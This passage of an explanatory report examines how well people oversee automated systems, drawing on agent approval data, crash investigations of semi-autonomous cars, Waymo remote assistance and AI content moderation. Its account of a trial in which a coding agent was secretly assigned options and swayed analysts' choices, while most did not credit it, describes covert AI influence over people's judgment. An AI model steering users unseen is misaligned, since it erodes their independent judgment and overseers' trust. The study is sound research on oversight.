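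The figures also may not describe how a typical person changes. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

People seem to be least involved in the hardest tasks. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. The figures rely on Claude's classification of each action, and Anthropic can't see any checks its customers make later.

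The agent's questions look more promising than routine approvals. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A question prompted by the agent's uncertainty gives the user a reason to think. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, just as a confidence score can miss errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

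### Whether overseeing an agent wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go beyond approval fatigue and apply Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to people who use agents. They add that agents may make the problem worse, because developers use people's approvals to judge and train them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward such output, which makes careful checking even less likely.

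The argument is plausible, but it combines fading attention with lost skill, which call for different remedies. Much of the evidence about agents comes from developers' own accounts, and nobody has yet measured the predicted training loop.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. That difference is real, but Anthropic's records suggest that users do adapt in some way. It is unclear whether their new habits catch more mistakes or only save time.

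People's impressions of how AI affects their own work can be wrong. Morey and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which software developers with AI tools took 19% longer to finish their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement is more worrying, because someone who can't tell whether a tool is saving them time may not be able to tell whether they are still checking its work.

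### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Approving commands is tedious, and many companies would be content to leave it to the agent as long as people still made the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes this division of work as the usual assumption about experts who work with agents. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom* with 50 professionals trained to infer cause and effect from data.

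The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advice service for a fictional farming cooperative. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and close it otherwise. The analysts first had to make four choices about method, each with two reasonable options. For example, they could measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of money spent, and count all farms equally or give large farms more weight.

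Before each choice, the agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, with even odds, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent was secretly instructed to make an honest case, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the evidence was clearly against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

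The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but its effect there was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance. The agent could still affect the recommendation through the choice of methods, because each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

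When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a study in which estate agents behaved similarly. Researchers manipulated the asking prices of houses, which swayed the estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the estate agents largely denied it.

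The trial shows that the analysts' judgments became less independent of the agent's. Following the agent didn't make them less accurate, because both options were reasonable each time, and a busy person might sensibly accept whichever one comes with a good argument. Some analysts may have found the argument convincing. But a board that sees an analyst's name on the report may think that a person weighed the choices separately from the AI, when on most of them the person's agreement adds very little. If many teams use the same model, they could all reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

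KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers published their analysis plan in advance, but only after the first 17 participants had started. This delay matters little because the effect is so large.

The trial also included people who worked without the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The typical analyst finished in 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. On these figures, professionals who let the agent make most of their choices did far better work than those who made their own.

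But the analysts chose for themselves whether to use the agent. Of the 61 recruited, 11 chose not to, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The percentages therefore amount to about six flawed analyses out of 11 without the agent, against three out of 50 with it. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so wide a gap, but the 11 may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their work, such as having less experience with modern coding tools or less interest in the task. The 86% is convincing because the coin flips, unlike the decision to work without the agent, had nothing to do with who the analysts were.

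## Driving: crash investigations and road data

An analyst who accepts an agent's poor suggestion can usually correct the report later, but someone supervising a car may have only two seconds to react. When a supervising driver fails, investigators can often recover what the car detected and where the driver was looking. Crash investigations therefore describe individual failures in more detail than almost any other evidence on backup roles, although they can't show how common those failures are.

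### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

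| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her, but classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
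| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and delays braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still delaying | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software predicted her path incorrectly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected her steady movement across the road. It treated unidentified objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would stay in their lanes. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside marked crossings.

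When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before responding. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but nothing told the operator that the delay had started. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. By then braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded an alert a fifth of a second before the collision.

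The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

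The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the journey. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. On an earlier lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

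About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned the same operator that it was about to hand back control, and she took over three seconds later. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the car first detecting the pedestrian. A warning at that moment might therefore have given even this operator just enough time to stop.

But the software had no basis for that warning, because it had classified the woman as a vehicle in another lane. Deferral would have helped only if the software had detected its own uncertainty. The designers could have treated its repeated reclassification of the same object as a sign of uncertainty and used it to trigger a warning, though this might have caused many false alarms.

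### The operator, the design and the employer

The operator chose to watch her phone. Uber's rules banned phone use, and its three-week training had taught her about the system's limits and about people crossing outside marked crossings. She had completed the route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB ruled out tiredness, drugs and lack of knowledge as factors, and named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause.

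The car's design made the safety driver's failure more dangerous. The software relied on her to act in emergencies but didn't warn her when one began. Uber had also disabled the Volvo system that might have stopped the car without her.

Her employer, Uber, had removed another safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. It introduced a tablet to make recording easier, but using it meant looking away from the road. Removing the second person also left nobody else in the car who might have noticed the hazard or objected to the phone.

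Uber's managers could have known that operators were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, camera footage showed 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers rarely reviewed footage unless someone had reported a problem, so they probably missed other cases. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

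The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash because it assessed risks poorly, oversaw its operators weakly and had no measures against complacency. It also listed the woman's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes. Uber later returned to two people per car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman without the operator's help.

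The operator knew that the car needed supervision, so her behaviour can't be explained by an explicit belief that it was fully autonomous. But she behaved as if it would cope for many seconds at a time. People also use phones while driving ordinary cars, and the NTSB compared her with an attentive driver, not a typical one. However, a driver steering by hand could hardly look down for 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 40 mph to travel nearly half a kilometre. So automation at least made much more extreme distraction possible.

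### Drivers supervising their own cars

Most people who supervise a car's automation have had much less training than Uber's operator. The NTSB has named inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of several crashes involving partially automated cars, including Teslas in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two later crashes. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but still requires them to supervise. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the stationary car's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit,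 killing the drivers of both stationary cars.

Both crashes happened at night, moments after a vehicle ahead had swerved around the stationary cars, much as in the test-track experiment in Sweden. In Philadelphia, that vehicle then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before hitting the stationary cars.

Collision Repair Mag quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the car's navigation system, because of overreliance on BlueCruise. The agency also named overreliance as a cause of the Philadelphia crash, along with alcohol, speeding and probable phone use. The effect of automation is harder to isolate in that crash, since drunk drivers also hit stationary vehicles when they steer themselves.

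Both Fords had a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, but the NTSB found two serious weaknesses in this system. One, shown by the San Antonio crash, was that a brief look at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning. If the warning appeared after five seconds of looking away, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and back for half a second would spend 89% of the time looking away without triggering it.

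In Philadelphia, the system couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something held in front of it, so a driver could use a phone in that position without getting a warning. Better cameras might solve this problem, but drivers on the Swedish test track crashed even while looking straight ahead.

The NTSB concluded that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably couldn't handle a stationary vehicle at motorway speed and at night. Ford's design left the driver as the main protection in these situations. Ford also let drivers turn off automatic emergency braking and use partial automation without the system that helps them keep to the speed limit. If the Philadelphia driver had been travelling at 45 mph, the car would have been more likely to warn her earlier or reduce the force of the crash.

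The NTSB recommended stronger federal standards for partial automation, better driver monitoring and changes to BlueCruise that would reduce speeding and improve drivers' attention. The recommendations went to Ford, the US Department of Transportation and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The NTSB noted that the European and American bodies that rate new cars already use stricter tests of driver monitoring.

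### How a jury divided the blame

The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts have to decide for themselves how to divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer.

The best-known example is Benavides v. Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

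In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, as 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive. McGee had already settled with the victims.

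Tesla argued that it shouldn't be liable for a distracted driver's actions. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. The case was still before a federal appeals court in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked the court to overturn the verdict (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama asked the court either to do the same or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them from $200 million to about $128 million.

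The jury's 33% is a judgment about responsibility, not an estimate of how much of the danger Autopilot caused or how much safer McGee would have been without it. Drivers drop their phones in ordinary cars too, though a driver who has to steer has a stronger reason not to bend down and look for the phone.

Another lawsuit was more directly about what Tesla had led drivers to expect. In 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a stationary fire engine in California at about 70 mph, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that a judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading in a pretrial ruling and let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla had misrepresented what the car could do. Tesla settled in September 2026, so a jury never decided whether the driver had relied on the name or on Tesla's claims. In the naming experiment described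 earlier, the more ambitious name and publicity raised drivers' expectations but didn't clearly make them miss the time limit for taking over.

### What a crash report cannot show

Crash investigators study trips that went wrong. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB investigated one of those trips in depth. Its report can't show how often operators prevented a crash on the other trips, or how many people would have died if Uber's employees had driven the same distance manually.

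Suppose that, over the same distance, drivers steering for themselves have ten fatal crashes and drivers supervising partial automation have six. Investigators might find an inattentive supervisor in all six and conclude that partial automation was dangerous, even though there were four fewer crashes with it. They could also find an inattentive supervisor in every crash if there were 14. A series of convincing investigations therefore can't show whether drivers do better or worse with partial automation than without it.

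The crashes that attract a full investigation are also unusual. In the roughly 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. In one of the other four, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

Investigators can also describe the same behaviour differently depending on whether automation was on. They are likely to call a driver distracted if the driver crashes after looking at a navigation screen while steering, but if the car was steering, they may attribute the distraction to overreliance. That could well be right, since drivers may look at screens for longer when the car is steering. But to show this, investigators would need to know how the same driver behaves without automation, or at least how similar drivers do.

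Early reports may be wrong about what the automation was doing. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver of a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas, killing a woman inside, had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. So the crash wasn't a case of a driver failing to notice the car's mistake.

### Comparing crash rates

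To find out whether partial automation makes driving safer, researchers need to count crashes and miles with the system on, then compare the crash rate with that of manual driving in similar conditions. In the United States, even the number of crashes is uncertain. The NTSB found that Ford's routine data collection didn't directly transmit signs of a crash such as airbag deployment, and that manufacturers differed in how they learned about crashes. It concluded that NHTSA's national data are probably incomplete.

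Companies may also count crashes by different rules. In a letter, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether NHTSA had examined Tesla's use of a five-second window in its safety statistics, compared with the 30 seconds NHTSA uses for reporting. If a driver switches off the system ten seconds before a crash, a 30-second window includes the crash but a five-second window doesn't. The office also asked whether Tesla could miss crashes that damage the car's ability to send data. These questions don't establish that Tesla's figures are wrong.

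Even a complete count of crashes can mislead if it is used to compare driving on different roads. Suppose that people driving by hand have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, and drive equally far on each, for an average of 2.5. If partial automation is used only on motorways and has 1.5 crashes per million miles, it will look 40% safer than manual driving, even though its crash rate is 50% higher than that of manual driving on motorways.

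Comparing insurance data for otherwise similar cars with and without partial automation can avoid some of these problems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and its sister organisation reported in 2024 finding no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which acts as a backup to the driver, had a much clearer benefit.

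This counts against the idea that partial automation is a major safety improvement, but it isn't evidence that the automation makes drivers worse than they would be unaided. Insurers usually know which equipment a car has, but not whether it was on during a crash. If owners use partial automation for only a small share of their driving, it could make those journeys considerably safer or more dangerous without changing their total number of claims much.

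Researchers have also filmed people during ordinary driving, in *naturalistic studies*. In one, the institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed drivers who borrowed cars for a month. As drivers got used to partial automation, they became more likely to take their hands off the wheel or do something else, such as use a phone. This supports the laboratory evidence that experience with a reliable system can make people less attentive. But the groups were small, and less attention doesn't necessarily mean more crashes.

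Driverless taxis have a more impressive safety record. Waymo reported in a letter to Senator Markey that its cars, over their first 127 million miles without a driver, had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is with unaided people, but it comes from the company and depends on how well the human figures match the streets and times of day that Waymo's cars drive. It also covers the whole service, so we can't tell from it how much the remote workers contributed.

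### What remote workers do

According to Waymo's letter, remote workers' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The cars sometimes request help even when the software's confidence is high enough to continue. Preventing imminent collisions is not part of the remote workers' role. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the remote worker acted after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had minor injuries.

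Waymo has one worker on duty for every 43 cars, but this ratio doesn't show how busy the workers are, because they don't watch particular cars. According to Waymo, its cars provide over 400,000 rides and drive over four million miles a week. With about 70 workers on duty at all times, that is roughly 34 rides and 340 miles per worker per hour. If one ride in ten led to a request that needed an answer, a worker would answer three or four an hour and spend most of the time waiting. If every ride led to two such requests, the worker would have less than a minute for each.

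Waymo hasn't published the actual rate. All seven companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether fading attention or time pressure is the greater danger. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks (Interiano, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, 2026), while Tesla told Markey that its staff usually do 7.5 hours of active work.

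Waymo judges its remote workers on both accuracy and speed. A worker who makes a mistake may not answer requests again until they have had more training, and Waymo retrains everyone every six months. These measures should discourage careless answers, but workers join only when a car sends a request, so they still have to understand a scene they haven't been following, unlike a driver stopped at a junction, who has seen what happened on the way there.

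### The school bus in Austin

In one official account, a remote worker's answer led a car to do the wrong thing. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop signs extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and stopped, as Texas law requires.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt.

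The car had already acted correctly before it requested help, so this is a clear example of a human backup making a decision worse. An expectation of autonomy doesn't explain the error, because the worker knew the car had requested an answer. The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the worker gave the wrong one.

Markey's office asked whether the worker had an American driving licence, or had seen outdated video because of a slow connection. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this worker was in Michigan. A short delay is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus's stop signs were still out when the car drove off. The worker may also have had a poor view of the bus, misunderstood the question or been careless.

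The incident also exposes a weakness in the assurance that a car can reject bad advice. If a worker suggests a path and a cyclist moves into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But if the car requests help because its software can't reliably determine whether a bus's signals are active, it may not have the information to reject a wrong answer. Cars could stay stopped unless both the software and the worker conclude that it is safe to go, but they would then get stuck more often.

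Five other human drivers also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. This is a small sample, but it suggests that an unaided driver would not have been a reliable alternative. The software's first decision, which was to stop, was better than both the worker's answer and the other drivers' decisions to pass.

Not every school-bus incident involving Waymo included this mistake, and remote workers may have had no part in many of them. NHTSA opened an investigation into the school-bus problem in October 2025, and in December, a month before the January incident, Waymo announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also examining an incident on 25 March 2026, when another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin.

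The NTSB's account of the January incident is preliminary. When the investigation opened, School Bus Fleet reported that the detailed report would take one to two years. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote workers.

To find out whether its cars would be safer without remote workers, Waymo would need to compare how often workers prevent a software mistake with how often they cause one the software would not have made. A single wrong answer from a worker can't show this. Waymo says it logs and regularly audits the exchanges between cars and workers, so it may already have much of the information it needs.

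## Content moderation and translation: workplace records and field experiments

Like Waymo, social media platforms keep records of what their software and their workers decide. EU law makes the largest platforms publish some of these records, so outsiders can see how much of the work the software does by itself. It is much harder to tell whether the software makes reviewers better or worse at judging posts.

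### How Facebook divides the work

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, describes both simple software and AI. Limits on posting speed stop many automated accounts, and a matching system usually removes exact or near-exact copies of posts that Meta has already judged to break its rules. AI handles unfamiliar posts. It can leave a post alone, remove it, send it to a reviewer, or demote it (show it to fewer people).

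According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post if it is nearly certain that the post breaks a rule. Demotion lets the software act on a doubtful post without using a reviewer's time. Excluding misinformation identified by fact-checkers, Meta lists about 1.2 million demotions in the EU over the six months and attributes all but 26 to automation. The demoted posts had not necessarily broken any rule.

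Meta says it ranks the review queue by how harmful a post is, how widely it spreads, and how likely it is to break a rule. Suppose a mild insult has a 90% chance of breaking a rule and will reach 50 people, while a possible threat of violence has a 30% chance and will reach 100,000. A queue ordered by expected harm would put the threat first, even though it probably breaks no rule. Reviewers therefore can't tell from a post's place in the queue whether the software rated it a probable violation.

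Some posts never reach a reviewer. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) quotes the message that some users received after reporting a post: "we weren't able to review your report this time".

Meta has a separate queue to guard against the opposite mistake, removing important content that broke no rule. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* explains that from 2020 the company ranked most of this queue by how sensitive the account was, how serious the alleged violation was and how severe the penalty was.

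Each decision a reviewer makes also trains the software. New software often starts with low confidence, so people make the final decisions. If tired reviewers keep letting one kind of insult through, the software may learn to let it through too.

### What the EU figures count

In those six months, Meta removed 23.8 million posts from Facebook in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The automated share varied greatly by rule.

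| Rule | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Spam accounts for nearly half of the total, and without it the automated share falls to 66%. Bullying makes up only 6% of all removals but 26% of those that weren't automatic, which fits Meta's explanation that bullying often needs a person's judgement. Because the software gets most of the easy posts, comparing its overall error rate with that of reviewers would be misleading.

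People review every notice from users who say that a post is illegal, although Meta applies the same decision to duplicates. Users sent about 654,000 of these notices, and roughly 19% led Meta to remove the content or restrict access to it. "Trusted flaggers", organisations that an EU country has approved to report illegal content, did much better, with 317 removals from 401 notices. (Meta couldn't assign another 339 of their notices to either Facebook or Instagram, and none of those led to a removal.)

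A reviewer handling ordinary users' notices therefore sees mostly content that can stay up. In the galaxy experiment described earlier, people made more mistakes on whichever kind of picture was more common. If reviewers do the same, they will remove too many acceptable posts. Meta's figures can't confirm this because they record only what reviewers decided, not whether those decisions were correct.

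### Why appeals don't give an error rate

Appeals offer some evidence of mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems over two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. This rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal if they think they have a good case.

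Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 15,000. If the reversals were right, at least 1.5% of the removals were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because some people with a good case never appeal. The Commission's total also doesn't separate decisions by software from decisions by people, so we can't tell from it which of them made the mistakes.

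Bodies independent of the platforms also hear some disputes. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These cases are even less typical, because the users cared enough to take their complaints further.

Appeals are also a poor way to find harmful posts that a platform has wrongly left up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, accepts disputes about such posts (*Transparency Report*, 2026). But people who see a harmful post can just scroll past it, so they have less reason to complain than people who lose a post or an account.

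The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. Platforms began using a common reporting format in 2026, which makes it easier to compare how many decisions each one makes. These reports might not show a decline in human reviewers' accuracy, because the required error rate is for the software.

Meta probably has better evidence. In Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), outside experts judged the company's internal accuracy audits well designed, if carried out as described. Meta could show whether automation had made its reviewers less accurate by publishing audits of similar mixes of posts from before and after each change in automation.

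The pandemic provided a rough test of relying less on people. In 2020, Facebook relied more on automation while its reviewers were mostly working remotely. YouTube also relied more on software that spring, and it removed many more videos than usual and reversed a larger share of the removals that users appealed. This suggests YouTube's reviewers had been preventing mistakes, but it doesn't show whether working alongside the software had made them more or less accurate.

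### Letting people choose where a model may act

Moderators could also decide in advance which posts a model may handle. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* with a model that detects toxic comments. The researchers had previously used a version of it to report comments on a Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to turn it off because it raised too many false alarms.

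In the experiment, people wrote rules by choosing words. If someone chose "you", the model could report a comment containing "you" only if it also classified the comment as toxic. It took no action on comments that contained none of the chosen words. Choosing "you" was useful on Wikipedia because the model was good at detecting whether the word was part of an attack.

The researchers recruited 240 online workers, and each wrote at least ten rules for either Wikipedia or Reddit comments. The model was trained on Wikipedia comments, so its training had not prepared it for Reddit. Some participants worked without the model, and their rules reported every comment containing a chosen word. Reddit moderators already use a tool that works this way.

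The researchers mainly measured *precision*, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. On Wikipedia, adding people's rules made the model more precise, and with or without those rules, the model did better than rules written by people who had no model. On Reddit, adding people's rules again improved on the model alone, but the combination was no better than simple word rules.

A stricter confidence threshold would not have made the model reliable on Reddit. Even if the model had reported only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, 42% of its reports would have been false alarms. People's rules compensated for some of these errors, but not enough to make the model worth using.

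One group, which saw a list of the 15 words that most often influenced the model's judgements, did worse on Reddit than people working without the model. Its rules, taken together, were less precise. Participants may have copied words from the list without checking them, including a swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly. A misleading hint therefore explains this result better than an expectation that the model would work without help. The harm also depended on the measure, since the average precision of individual rules was about the same in every group.

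The system in the experiment didn't flag any comments that the rules didn't cover, so its high precision doesn't mean that it found most of the toxic ones. The participants also weren't experienced moderators, who know their own forums and might write better rules.

Writing rules is a different job from judging posts one at a time. Lai and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment closer to a reviewer's work, Carton, Mei and Resnick's *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, whose title states the result. But none of these records or experiments compares professional moderators' accuracy on the same posts with and without the software's verdict. To test this, a platform could give the same posts to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and show the verdict to only one group.

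### Fewer reviewers in 2026

Platforms are now replacing many reviewers instead of studying how well they work with software. In March 2026, Meta said it would let AI lead enforcement only where it had consistently outperformed Meta's existing systems in every test. People would still make some decisions, such as those on final appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta also planned to use fewer outside companies that supply reviewers.

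Meta quickly shifted content review from people to AI. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced people on 50% of all review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) also reports the company's 50% figure.

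Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that TikTok removed over 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, more than 97% of them through automated detection. In August 2025, the company had announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, describes hundreds of further job losses at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain, with some of the work moving elsewhere.

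People have more work left than the 97% figure suggests. The remaining 3% could be as many as 5.6 million videos in three months. The figure also covers only removals, so it leaves out every video that a reviewer watched and decided to keep.

Meta mainly defends the change by saying that its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and finds 10% more violations. But in a Guardian report summarised in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), staff said that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it shouldn't. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which an employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

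Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of posts wrong in every language. If the AI gets 8% wrong in the languages that make up 90% of posts, and 15% wrong in the other languages, its average error rate is 8.7%. It would make 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers overall, but speakers of those other languages would face 50% more.

The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the earlier rate, but the increase is hard to interpret because the group may have heard about more cases, and some of the takedowns may have been justified.

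Meta's definition of a mistake is also unclear. Meta compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models learned from reviewers' past decisions. If a "mistake" means disagreeing with an experienced reviewer, this comparison can't detect errors that those reviewers share with the AI.

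The Decoder adds that Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The two models may be uncertain about different posts, so the switch could change which posts reviewers receive and what kinds of mistakes they need to look for. If reviewers had learned when not to trust Gemini, that knowledge could quickly go out of date.

Meta's test also provides no evidence about whether the remaining reviewers have become worse at their work. If their accuracy falls, harder posts or overworked teams could be the cause, regardless of what reviewers expect of the AI.

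### Correcting a machine's draft

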